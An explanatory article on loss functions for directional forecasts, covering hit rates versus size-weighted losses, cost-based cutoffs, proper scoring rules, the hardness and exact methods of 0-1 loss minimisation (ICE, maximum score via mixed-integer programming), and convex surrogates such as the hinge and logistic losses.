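# Surrogate loss functions for directional forecasts: replacing the 0-1 loss in training

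## Deciding what a directional forecast should get right

A directional forecast predicts which side of a reference value an outcome will fall on. The reference value is usually zero, so the two sides are "up" and "down", as when an investor forecasts whether a share will gain or lose value tomorrow. It can also be a benchmark, such as last year's sales or the revenue that analysts expect a company to report. The natural way to judge directional forecasts is to count the wrong ones. But it is hard to train a model on that count, because it changes in jumps as the model's parameters change smoothly, so forecasters usually train on a substitute called a surrogate loss. Before choosing a surrogate, a forecaster has to decide what it should stand in for, and the count of wrong forecasts is only one option.

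### Scores, calls and losses

Most models output a real number, the score, whose sign gives the predicted direction. A score of +0.3 predicts a rise, and −0.3 predicts a fall. The true direction is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and the margin is the true direction times the score. A score of +0.3 before a fall therefore has a margin of −1 × 0.3 = −0.3. Correct predictions have positive margins. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, regardless of the size of the score, so margins of −0.3 and −30 both give a loss of 1.

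Averaging over a sample gives the average loss. One wrong call in four makes (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and the hit rate, the share of calls that are right, is 1 − 0.25 = 75%. The expected loss puts probabilities in place of the sample: if a price rises with probability 0.6, the call "up" has an expected 0-1 loss of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. (The term "hit rate" has a second meaning. Weather forecasters, and some economists such as Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, use it for the share of actual events, say recessions, that the forecaster saw coming. Here it always means the share of all calls that were right.)

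Training needs a surrogate because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient and is not convex. The gradient is the rate at which a loss changes as the score, or a parameter behind the score, changes, and the usual training methods work by following it downhill. Suppose the price rises and the model moves its score from −0.3 to −0.2. The score has moved in the right direction, but the 0-1 loss stays at 1, so the gradient is (1 − 1)/0.1 = 0 and doesn't show which way to adjust the score. A loss is convex if its curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, which guarantees that a minimum found by going downhill is as low as any other. The 0-1 loss is 1 at a margin of −3 and 0 at a margin of +1, so the line between those points passes through 0.5 at a margin of −1, but the loss there is 1. A surrogate loss fixes one or both problems. The squared margin loss, (1 − margin)²,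 fixes both, since it falls from 1.69 to 1.44 as the margin goes from −0.3 to −0.2 and is convex.

### What the loss is for

A forecaster uses a loss to set a model's parameters in training, to choose between trained models (for instance, by comparing two sets of predictors on held-out data), and to evaluate how well the chosen forecast serves whoever will act on it. Only training needs a gradient. A forecaster can compare finished models by counting their wrong calls or adding up the money they would have made, so there is no particular reason to use a smooth surrogate for that comparison.

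Researchers disagree about whether the training loss should match the evaluation loss. Lee calls a mismatch a logical inconsistency and warns that it can distort comparisons between models. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, object more specifically that logit and probit, the two standard models for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, are fitted to match the probabilities as well as possible overall, without regard to where the decision switches from yes to no. If the model's form is slightly wrong, even in ways that standard tests struggle to detect, the resulting decisions can be arbitrarily poor. *Forecasting and loss functions*, an article about forecasting competitions, argues instead that matching is impractical because any one forecast has many uses, and that there is little evidence it would change which methods perform best.

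Much of this disagreement seems to depend on how wrong the model is. Jordà and Taylor (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, point out that any proper loss leads to the true parameters when the model is correctly specified, so the choice hardly matters, but that different losses lead to different estimates when the model only approximates the truth. Models of financial returns are surely approximate. The organisers of a competition cannot know what readers will do with a forecast, whereas someone building a forecast of direction often knows exactly which decision depends on it.

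The evaluation loss, at least, needs to be named in advance. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows why with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the process that generates the data and reports the true conditional mean, which is the mean given everything known on the day. A "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the mean minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster who knows that absolute error will be the test, and so reports the median, has an average absolute error of 0.86, lower than both.

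### The sign of the median and the sign of the mean

The distinction between median and mean also matters for directional forecasts. Let Y be the return, assumed never to be exactly zero, and let all probabilities be conditional on what the forecaster knows. A forecast of "up" is wrong with probability P(Y < 0), and a forecast of "down" with probability P(Y > 0). So "up" has the smaller expected 0-1 loss when P(Y > 0) is above one half, meaning that the median of Y is positive. The best forecast under the 0-1 loss is therefore the sign of the conditional median.

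Now multiply the 0-1 loss by the absolute size of the realised move, so that missing a 2% fall costs twice as much as missing a 1% rise. Under this size-weighted 0-1 loss, the expected cost of calling "up" is the probability of a fall times the average size of a fall. The expected cost of calling "down" is the probability of a rise times the average size of a rise. The second cost minus the first is

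P(Y > 0) × (average rise) − P(Y < 0) × (average fall) = E[Y],

the mean return. So "up" is the cheaper call exactly when the mean is positive, and the best call is the sign of the conditional mean.

The median and mean of a return can have opposite signs. For example, a return that is +1% with probability 0.6 and −2% with probability 0.4 has a median of +1% but a mean of 0.6 × 1% − 0.4 × 2% = −0.2%.

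| | Call "up" | Call "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected 0-1 loss | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected size-weighted 0-1 loss (%) | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Expected return from trading on the call | −0.2% | +0.2% |

A trader who goes short every day here (sells in order to profit from a fall) makes money despite being wrong six days in ten, while one who buys every day is right more often but slowly goes broke. The buyer's returns resemble those from selling insurance, with a small premium most months and an occasional large claim. If returns are symmetrically distributed, the median and the mean coincide and the conflict between hit rate and profit disappears, so the practical question is how skewed the returns are when the mean is close to zero.

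Some authors write the size-weighted loss differently. Lee lists a "trading return" loss, which is the negative of the forecast's sign times the return, so a correct forecast before a 2% move scores −2 and a wrong one scores +2. This equals twice the size-weighted 0-1 loss minus the size of the move. Since the size of the move doesn't depend on the forecast, the two versions rank any set of forecasts identically.

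The conflict can also arise between two forecasters when returns are symmetric. Jordà and Taylor construct an example with two trading signals and a currency return that is +2, +1, −1 or −2 percent with equal probability. Signal A predicts the small moves perfectly but has heavy random noise on the large ones, while Signal B predicts the large moves perfectly but is noisy on the small ones.

| | Root mean squared error | Right calls | Average profit per period (%) |
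|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 7.07 | 79% | 0.66 |
| Signal B | 7.07 | 77% | 1.04 |

Signals A and B have the same squared error. A has a slightly higher hit rate, but B earns over 50% more. The difference in earnings comes from whether a forecaster's mistakes fall on the days with large moves. Skewness plays no part, because the mean and median return are both zero before any signal arrives.

### Unequal costs and the cutoff they imply

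Size weighting is one case of a more general problem, in which the two kinds of wrong call have different costs. Elliott and Lieli set it up as a table of four payoffs, one for each combination of call and outcome. What matters is how much a right call gains over a wrong one, separately for rises and for falls. Let a be the cost of calling "up" before a fall and b the cost of calling "down" before a rise, and let p be the probability of a rise. Calling "up" costs (1 − p) × a on average and calling "down" costs p × b, so "up" is the better call when

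p > a / (a + b).

When both errors lose the same amount, the cutoff is 1/2 and the rule reduces to the 0-1 rule. In the two-outcome example, a wrong "up" loses 2 and a wrong "down" loses 1, so the cutoff is 2/3. The two losses disagree because the probability of a rise, 0.6, lies between the two cutoffs.

The cutoff can be far from one half. In Elliott and Lieli's example of credit card fraud, checking a legitimate transaction probably costs less than letting a stolen card through. If the unnecessary check costs $5 and the missed fraud costs $495, the bank should check whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 5/(5 + 495), or 1%. A bank that minimised its number of wrong calls would check only when fraud was more likely than not, and so would check almost no transactions.

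Lee gives the same rule in terms of quantiles. The best call is the sign of the return's conditional quantile at level b/(a + b), which is the median when the two costs are equal. In the two-outcome example, the level is 1/3. The return is −2% with probability 0.4, which exceeds 1/3, so the quantile is −2% and the call is "down".

A fraud department roughly knows its costs before the outcome, but a trader does not, because the size of the move is also uncertain. The average sizes of rises and falls therefore take the place of b and a. Those averages can change with conditions, which changes the cutoff. Elliott and Lieli allow for this by letting the payoffs depend on the same variables that predict the outcome. Trading costs complicate the calculation further. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for tying the evaluation of forecasts to the decisions they serve.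 It works through a two-state, two-action problem and then considers when a trader could exploit predictability in the stock market after paying trading costs.

The forecaster's task is easier because the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the probability lies. A model can have the probability wrong nearly everywhere and still make the same calls as the true probabilities would, provided its curve crosses the cutoff at the right places and stays on the right side in between. Elliott and Lieli conclude that some of the effort spent fitting the whole probability curve is wasted, and that a model needs only enough flexibility to get the crossing points right. Their weighting also has a part that scales the stakes of each case without moving the cutoff. This part makes no difference in large samples if the model can reproduce the best rule exactly. Otherwise, the stakes determine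 which cases the model gets right and which it gets wrong.

### Weighting by size or plain counting

The argument for weighting by size is strong in trading. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, make it for economic forecasts generally. They argue that a directional forecast has economic value to the extent that it gets the sign right when the move is large, so the loss should include both the realised sign and the realised magnitude. They build on a loss function that Granger, Pesaran and Skouras proposed, and find it more robust to outlying forecasts than the traditional losses. This makes sense because the loss uses only the sign of the forecast, so a forecast of +50% incurs the same loss as one of +0.5%. The loss is still sensitive to outlying outcomes. One 20% crash weighs as much as twenty 1% moves, and a model's average size-weighted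 loss over a few years may depend mostly on a handful of days.

The weighting matters more in some cases than in others. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) develops a test for users who care about the return and not just its direction. The exchange-rate forecasters in a survey by the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, look better by that standard than by direction alone. In *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, Bürgi (2025) applied further tests to that survey's euro-dollar forecasts and found some profitability and some accuracy, but the forecasters did not beat a simple time-series model. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters, Bürgi found that extreme values were not the main source of predictive value up to two quarters ahead. Large moves can dominate a forecast's value, but a forecaster should check whether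 they do.

The plain hit rate is useful even to a trader. According to a teaching text from The Economics Network, Leitch and Tanner (1991) found that profits were more strongly related to directional accuracy than to conventional measures of forecast error. They compared directional accuracy with measures such as squared error, so their result is little evidence of how the plain hit rate compares with one weighted by the size of each move.

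The case for simply counting hits and misses is strongest when the consequences depend on which side of a benchmark the outcome falls, and hardly at all on how far from it. Company results are the standard example. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) counts a revenue forecast as a hit if it is on the same side of the analysts' consensus as the revenue the company later reports, regardless of the size of the surprise. If the consensus is 100 and the company reports 101, a forecast of 110 is a hit and a forecast of 99.5 is a miss, although the second is much closer to the reported figure. The forecast, the consensus and the result can fall in six orders, and the forecast misses only in the two where the consensus is in the middle.

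This argument holds only if the benchmark is the one people react to. *Winning is not enough* (Heater, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documents that analysts' forecast errors and the market's reactions to them have moved in opposite directions over time, and concludes that analyst forecasts have become a less useful benchmark of what the market expects. Correctly forecasting whether a result will land above or below the consensus may therefore be less useful than it once was to someone trading on the news.

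### The right call without an honest probability

Many directional models estimate a probability and then convert it into a call of "up" or "down". The 0-1 loss scores only the call, so a good hit rate isn't evidence that the probabilities are good. If the true probability of a rise is 0.51, the best call is "up", and it is the same at 0.99. The forecaster will be wrong 49% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, but a model can minimize the 0-1 loss without distinguishing between them.

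A scoring rule assigns a penalty or reward to a quoted probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no quote has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other quote has a worse one. The 0-1 loss, applied to the call that a quoted probability implies, is proper but not strictly proper. In the two-outcome example, the true probability of "up" is 0.6, and the expected penalties for three quotes are as follows.

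| Quoted probability of "up" | 0-1 loss | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.400 | 0.498 | 0.248 |
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.392 |

Squared error, known in this setting as the Brier score, is lowest for the honest quote. Absolute error keeps falling as the quote moves towards 1, so it rewards exaggeration and is improper. The 0-1 loss is the same for the honest quote and the exaggerated one. Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, correct a claim, common on statistics blogs, that the misclassification rate is improper. It is proper because an honest quote never has a worse expected score than any other. They agree with the critics that it has serious limitations as a measure of performance, and they show that absolute error becomes the misclassification rate when the rule replaces each quote with the forecaster's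 best exaggeration.

Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem of Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of simple decision losses, one for each possible cutoff. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts much more weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1. A rule is strictly proper when every interval of cutoffs, however narrow, has some weight. The 0-1 loss puts all of its weight on one half, so it is indifferent to any error in a probability that doesn't cross one half. This doesn't matter to a user whose costs are equal, but it does to the trader in the two-outcome example, whose cutoff is 2/3. A quoted probability of 0.6 is enough for the trader to choose "down", while a bare call of "up" could mean 0.6 or 0.9, which are on opposite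 sides of the cutoff.

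## Minimising the number of wrong calls directly: why it is hard and when it can be done

A forecaster who has chosen the 0-1 loss, plain or weighted by size, could try to minimise it directly in training instead of using a surrogate. This is easy with one or two predictors, but the computation grows so fast with each extra predictor that exact minimisation is impractical for most models. Even where it is feasible, the rule with the fewest wrong calls in a short sample may forecast badly.

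### A staircase from six days

This example uses six days of data and one predictor, x. The rule calls "up" when x is above a threshold t, so the score is x − t.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True direction | down | up | down | down | up | up |

As t moves from left to right, the loss changes only when t passes one of the days.

| Threshold t | Days with wrong calls (x) | Average 0-1 loss |
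|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 3/6 |
| 1 to 2 | 3, 4 | 2/6 |
| 2 to 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3/6 |
| 3 to 4 | 2, 4 | 2/6 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 5 to 6 | 2, 5 | 2/6 |
| above 6 | 2, 5, 6 | 3/6 |

This loss is flat between jumps, so gradient descent started at t = 1.5 stays there. A search that tries small moves and keeps only improvements also gets stuck in this local minimum, because small moves leave the loss at 2/6 and slightly larger ones in either direction raise it to 3/6. The loss is lowest between t = 4 and t = 5. All thresholds in that range have the same loss, but t = 4.1 and t = 4.9 give opposite calls on a future day with x = 4.5.

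A single day can move the minimum a long way. Without the day at x = 4, the step from 1 to 2 and the step from 3 to 5 tie for the minimum, each with one wrong call in five. If each wrong call is weighted by the size of the move, the loss is still a staircase, but the heights of the steps change. Suppose the rise at x = 2 was 5% and every other move was 1%. The best step then runs from 1 to 2, where the wrongly called moves total 2%, compared with 5% on the step with the fewest wrong calls.

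With one predictor, x, a program can find the threshold with the fewest wrong calls by sorting the days by x and moving the threshold past them one at a time. Each move changes one call, so updating the count of wrong calls takes a single addition or subtraction, and the search is quick even for millions of days.

### How the difficulty grows with the number of predictors

A linear rule with several predictors multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and an intercept, and calls "up" if the total is positive. The boundary between "up" and "down" is a line when there are two predictors, a plane when there are three, and in general a hyperplane. There are infinitely many hyperplanes but only finitely many ways in which they can split a given set of days. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, start from a formula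 that Cover proved in 1965. For N points and D predictors, the number of distinct splits is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning, for two predictors, that no three lie on a line. For the six days above it gives 2 × (1 + 5) = 12. The seven steps, together with the seven for the reversed rule ("up" below t), make 14, but "always up" and "always down" each appear twice.

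For 250 days, about a year of trading, the number of splits is as follows.

| Predictors | Distinct splits of 250 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 62,252 |
| 3 | 5.1 million |
| 5 | 15.6 billion |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10^17 |

The count grows roughly as N^D. Doubling the number of days multiplies it by 8 with three predictors and by about 1,000 with ten.

An algorithm might not need to check every split, but there is strong evidence that none is fast in every case. The problem is NP-hard when the number of predictors can grow, so an algorithm whose running time always grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

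Finding a nearly best linear rule is also hard. Ben-David, Eiron and Long, in *On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements*, credit earlier researchers with showing that finding the exact best rule is hard, and prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 415/418 of the best possible number of right calls. If the best rule gets 836 days in 1,000 right, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 830, unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy as many two-part conditions as possible. Each variable becomes a predictor and each condition a small cluster of data points, so a good linear rule translates back into a good solution of the puzzle. A puzzle with more variables needs more predictors, so the hardness comes from D, not N.

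Guruswami and Raghavendra later proved a much stronger hardness result. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026) summarise it in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* as showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish data on which some linear rule is almost always right from data on which no linear rule does much better than a coin toss.

These are worst-case results, and a forecaster's data may be easier. If some linear rule makes no mistakes, standard methods find one quickly, but that is unlikely with market data. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that in each of their hard examples, a ball separates the two kinds of point perfectly. The difficulty therefore comes partly from requiring a flat boundary.

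For a fixed number of predictors, Munteanu and colleagues report that exact algorithms with running time of order N^D exist, and they give reasons to think this can't be improved much. One of their lower bounds assumes a conjecture about how long it takes to detect whether D + 1 points lie on a common hyperplane. The same bound holds without the conjecture for algorithms that use the data only to check which side of a hyperplane a point is on, as nearly all known ones do.

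Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and NP-hardness doesn't either. Many other lower bounds in computer science relied on this hypothesis, which was that 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with three-part conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The refutation has had no practical effect on running times so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

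### Trying every boundary that matters

Cover's formula gives the number of splits but not a way to list them. He and Little's algorithm, incremental cell enumeration (ICE), only needs to check hyperplanes that pass through D of the data points. With two predictors, the best line can be slid, without crossing any point, until it touches one, and then rotated about that point until it touches a second. This changes no calls on the other points, and a tiny nudge can put each of the two touching points on its correct side. So the best line through two points, counting mistakes only among the others, has as few mistakes as the best line overall. In the six-day example, a threshold placed exactly at x = 4 makes one mistake among the other five days, which matches the minimum in the table.

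The algorithm works as follows.

1. Fit a hinge-loss model (a support vector machine, or SVM) to get a first candidate, and sort the points by their distance from its boundary.
2. Bring in the points one at a time, adding each new point to the smaller combinations already stored, to build up every combination of D points.
3. For each complete combination, compute the hyperplane through its points and count the mistakes, l, among the other N − D.
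4. Get the count for the reversed rule without further checking, since it is N − D − l.
5. Keep the hyperplane if it beats the best so far, and discard the combination to save memory.

There are about N^D combinations, and each requires a check of up to N points, so the running time grows as N^(D+1). This is a factor of N worse than the best known bound, but the method is simple and runs well on parallel hardware. For 150 points and three predictors, He and Little put the worst case at 1.2 seconds. They estimate that an earlier exact method, which searches over assignments of points to classes, would need about 317 years. At the same rate of growth, ICE would take about a day on ten years of daily data with three predictors, and more than a year with four.

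Curved boundaries are possible but take a lot of computation. A quadratic boundary in two predictors is a linear boundary in five, because the two squares and the product also count as predictors. On four simulated sets of 100 points with noisy quadratic boundaries, the exact quadratic rule made 9, 16, 17 and 16 mistakes, while an SVM with a quadratic kernel made 17, 26, 21 and 22.

For a forecaster, accuracy on new data matters more. He and Little compared ICE with hinge and logistic fits on standard benchmark datasets, using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, five times over. They could solve the problem exactly for six of the datasets. The table gives the percentage of right calls in training and then in testing.

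| Points, predictors | Exact (ICE) | Hinge (SVM) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 5 | 81.8 / 61.3 | 71.9 / 60.0 | 76.5 / 58.7 |
| 89, 6 | 95.5 / 83.3 | 92.1 / 85.6 | 91.0 / 82.2 |
| 283, 3 | 77.4 / 74.4 | 72.2 / 71.2 | 72.4 / 72.3 |
| 502, 4 | 79.5 / 74.1 | 75.0 / 72.7 | 76.1 / 73.3 |
| 704, 2 | 96.9 / 97.6 | 96.8 / 97.0 | 96.0 / 96.0 |
| 975, 3 | 94.5 / 94.2 | 94.1 / 93.7 | 94.1 / 93.7 |

The exact rule always makes the fewest wrong calls in training, because it is fitted to do so. In testing it beats the logistic fit on all six datasets and the hinge fit on five. (Linear discriminant analysis, an older method, narrowly beats it on the set of 283 points.) But its average lead over the hinge fit falls from 3.9 percentage points in training to 0.8 in testing, and its lead over the logistic fit falls from 3.2 to 1.4. He and Little conclude that exact solutions don't necessarily overfit.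 That seems right, but on the two smallest datasets the exact rule's hit rate drops by 20 and 12 points between training and testing, and some of the test differences are well within the variation between folds.

Results were more encouraging on eight larger datasets, where an exact solution was impractical. He and Little split the data into blocks, solved each block exactly, kept the blocks whose best rules made the fewest mistakes, and repeated this until the remaining data was small enough for ICE. The resulting rule isn't guaranteed to be the best, but it had the highest test accuracy on seven of the eight datasets. On the largest, with 51,433 points and three predictors, its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 82.7% for the hinge fit and 79.7% for the logistic fit.

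An approximate minimum may be all a forecaster needs. Munteanu and colleagues note that the hit rate measured on a sample has an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. With 2,500 days and three predictors, that error is of the order of √(3/2,500), or 3.5 percentage points, so there is little point in computing for a day to raise the hit rate by a tenth of a point.

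### Maximum score and the mixed-integer program

Econometricians have worked on the same problem since the 1970s under the name of maximum score estimation. Manski's estimator chooses the weights b that maximise

Σ (Y − 1/2) × [1 if the score b′X is positive, 0 otherwise],

where Y is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. Each "up" call adds 1/2 before a rise and subtracts 1/2 before a fall, while "down" calls add nothing. The sum equals half the difference between the number of right calls and the number of falls in the sample. The number of falls is fixed, so maximising the score is the same as minimising the 0-1 loss. In the six-day example, the best threshold gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Replacing 1/2 with another cutoff handles unequal costs, and maximum utility estimation, which Elliott and Lieli study, extends the idea to payoffs that vary from case to case.

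The model appeals to economists because it makes weaker assumptions than logit and probit. It requires only that the probability of a rise crosses one half where the score crosses zero.

Florios and Skouras (2008), in *Exact computation of max weighted score estimators*, turned the problem into a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and everything else is linear. Standard software can solve such programs exactly. Let s_t be the true direction on day t (+1 or −1), let w_t be the weight on that day, and let z_t be a variable that can be 1 only if the call is right. The program is to choose the coefficients β and the z's to

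- maximise Σ w_t × z_t
- subject to s_t × (β_1 x_t1 + … + β_k x_tk) ≥ −M_t × (1 − z_t) for every day t
- with each z_t equal to 0 or 1, β_1 = 1, and every other β between −10 and 10.

The left side of the constraint is the margin. If z_t = 1, the right side is zero, so the margin can't be negative and the call is right. If z_t = 0, the right side is −M_t, and M_t is large enough that the constraint has no effect. With every w_t set to 1, the objective counts right calls. Setting w_t to the absolute size of the move gives the size-weighted loss. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change any call, so fixing β_1 at 1 restricts only the sign of the first coefficient. A forecaster who doesn't know that sign can solve the program once with β_1 = 1 and once with β_1 = −1.

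The limits on the coefficients determine how large M_t has to be. GAMS's *Computation of Horowitz's work-trip mode choice model estimates*, a published implementation of the unweighted program, sets M_t to |x_t1| plus 10 times the sum of the other |x_tj|, which is the largest absolute value the score can reach. In the six-day example, β_1 multiplies x and the second coefficient is −t, so the day at x = 2 has M = 2 + 10 = 12. With t = 4.5, the margin on that day is −2.5. Setting z = 1 would require a margin of at least zero, so z must be 0.

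Solvers usually begin by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem whose solution is an upper limit on the number of right calls. They then fix some of the z's at 0 or 1, solve again, and discard any branch whose limit is below the number of right calls made by the best rule found so far. The limits are often loose, so the solver may have to explore a great many branches. In the example, the wrong call at x = 2 could have z = 1 − 2.5/12 = 0.79, which adds 0.79 of a right call to the limit. He and Little found that a mixed-integer solver was faster than the older exact method on small problems but unpredictable, and that it hadn't finished after three hours on larger ones. They used the free solver GLPK, and commercial solvers are often much faster.

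The GAMS example uses data on 842 commuters in Washington, DC, in the late 1960s, who chose between driving and another way of getting to work. The predictors are differences in cost and travel time and the number of cars in the household. Earlier researchers had estimated the maximum score model on these data with heuristic searches. Florios and Skouras report that the exact estimates lead to a different economic interpretation, so the earlier searches must have stopped short of the optimum.

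### Why an exact minimum can still be a poor forecast

The maximum score estimator's error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) cites Kim and Pollard's result that the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations. For most estimators the rate is n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, rather than four times as much.

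A single threshold shows where the rate comes from. Suppose the probability of a rise increases smoothly with x and passes one half at the true threshold, but the chosen threshold is too high by a small distance d. This changes the calls only on days when x falls between the two thresholds, and the share of such days is proportional to d. On those days the probability of a rise differs from one half by at most an amount proportional to d, so each changed call adds little to the expected loss. The expected loss therefore rises only in proportion to d².

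The sample has to reveal this small difference through noise. Only the days between the two thresholds help to compare them, and there are about n × d of those. The random part of the difference in average loss is therefore of order √(nd)/n = √(d/n). The estimator can't reliably reject thresholds for which the noise exceeds the true difference, and the two are equal when d² = √(d/n), which gives d = n^(−1/3). With a smooth loss, every day contributes to the comparison, and the noise is of order d/√n. Setting that equal to d² gives d = n^(−1/2). (Horowitz's smoothed maximum score estimator, which replaces the step with a smooth curve, converges faster than the original for related reasons.)

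The slow rate harms the calls less than the coefficients. An error of d in the threshold raises expected loss by only about d², so the excess loss falls as n^(−2/3). A forecaster who cares only about the hit rate can tolerate a badly placed threshold if rises and falls are almost equally likely on the days near it.

The greater danger in a short sample is mistaking luck for skill. Suppose that the direction of the market is a fair coin toss and the predictor is worthless. As the threshold moves past each day in turn, the number of right calls follows a random walk, and an exact search picks the highest point. On average, the hit rate in training at that point exceeds 50% by about 0.8/√N. The best threshold is therefore right about 55% of the time in training with 250 days, and about 52.5% with 1,000 days, although its true hit rate is still 50%. These figures are for one predictor and one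 adjustable number. Three predictors allow 5.1 million splits of the same 250 days, and the best of those will have an even higher hit rate in training.

### Using only the signs that the data establish

Horowitz and Lee keep Manski's model but work out only what it implies about the case being forecast, without searching for a single best rule. Their main method is for predictors that take a limited number of values, so many observations share each combination. For each combination, the forecaster computes the share of rises and a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval is above the cutoff, the score for that combination must be at least zero, and if it is entirely below, the score must be at most zero. If the interval contains the cutoff, that combination imposes no constraint.

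Each constraint is linear in the coefficients, so the forecaster can solve two linear programs to find the highest and lowest scores a new case could have under all the constraints. The call is "up" if the whole range lies above zero and "down" if it lies below. If the range includes both positive and negative scores, the rule abstains, or randomises when a call is compulsory. Horowitz and Lee prove that abstaining minimises the worst-case regret, provided that the loss from abstaining is no greater than the loss from either kind of mistake.

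Linear programs are quick to solve, so the method can handle far more data than mixed-integer programs, which studies usually apply to no more than about a thousand observations, according to Horowitz and Lee. One of their applications has more than two million observations on the age at which women in sub-Saharan Africa married. The rule classified 92 of the 104 combinations of age, drought and birth cohort and left 12 undecided. Another application uses 2,880 employer ratings of résumés, grouped by grades and internships into 12 groups. The rule classified four groups as worth calling back and four as rejections, and left four undecided. A logit model put six groups in each category without indicating which classifications were doubtful.

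The caution is a drawback in smaller samples. In simulations based on the résumé data, Horowitz and Lee compared the estimated rule with the rule based on the true probabilities. With 95% confidence intervals and constant noise, the two disagreed about a new candidate in 51% of samples of 2,880 observations, 12% of samples of 5,760 and 1.5% of samples of 8,640. Most of these disagreements seem to have been abstentions, since randomising instead of abstaining reduced the 51% to 24%.

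Market data would be harder. Financial predictors are mostly continuous, so the forecaster has to group them into ranges and know in advance whether each predictor raises or lowers the probability. The probabilities are also close to one half. If prices rise on 53% of days in some group, a 95% interval excludes one half only after about 1,070 days in that group alone, or more than four years of trading, and correcting for tests on several groups raises the number further. On daily returns the rule would probably abstain most of the time, which may suit a trader who can stay out of the market but not a forecaster who has to make a call every day.

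## Choosing a convex surrogate: hinge, logistic, exponential and squared margin losses

Most forecasters avoid exact search by training on a convex function of the margin instead of the 0-1 loss. If the score is linear in the coefficients, the average loss is convex in them, and standard software can minimise it with millions of observations. But the coefficients that minimise it can predict direction less accurately than the best rule of the same form.

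### Four losses and their best scores

Write m for the margin. The four usual choices are as follows.

| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1, for comparison | 1 if the call is wrong, 0 if right | 1 | 1 (by convention) | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Squared margin | (1 − m)² | 9 | 1 | 1 |

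Support vector machines use the hinge loss. The logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the logit model. AdaBoost, which adds up many simple rules, minimises the exponential loss. Minimising the squared margin loss is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the true direction on the predictors, because (1 − m)² equals the squared difference between the direction and the score.

The losses differ most at extreme margins. At a margin of −6, the logistic loss is 6 and the hinge loss is 7, but the squared loss is 49 and the exponential loss is 403, so one confident mistake can dominate an exponential fit. Only the squared loss rises again once the margin passes 1, so a correct forecast with a margin of 2 has the same squared loss as a score of zero.

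To see what each loss estimates, take a case in which the probability of a rise is p. If φ is the loss, a score of s has an expected loss of

p × φ(s) + (1 − p) × φ(−s).

For the logistic loss, setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to s to zero gives e^s = p/(1 − p), so the best score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For the hinge loss, the expected loss is 1 − (2p − 1)s between s = −1 and s = 1. This is a straight line, so the minimum is at s = 1 if a rise is more likely than a fall and at s = −1 if it is less likely.

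| Loss | Best score | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | +1 if p > 1/2, −1 if p < 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.405 | 2.197 |
| Exponential | half the log-odds | 0.203 | 1.099 |
| Squared margin | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

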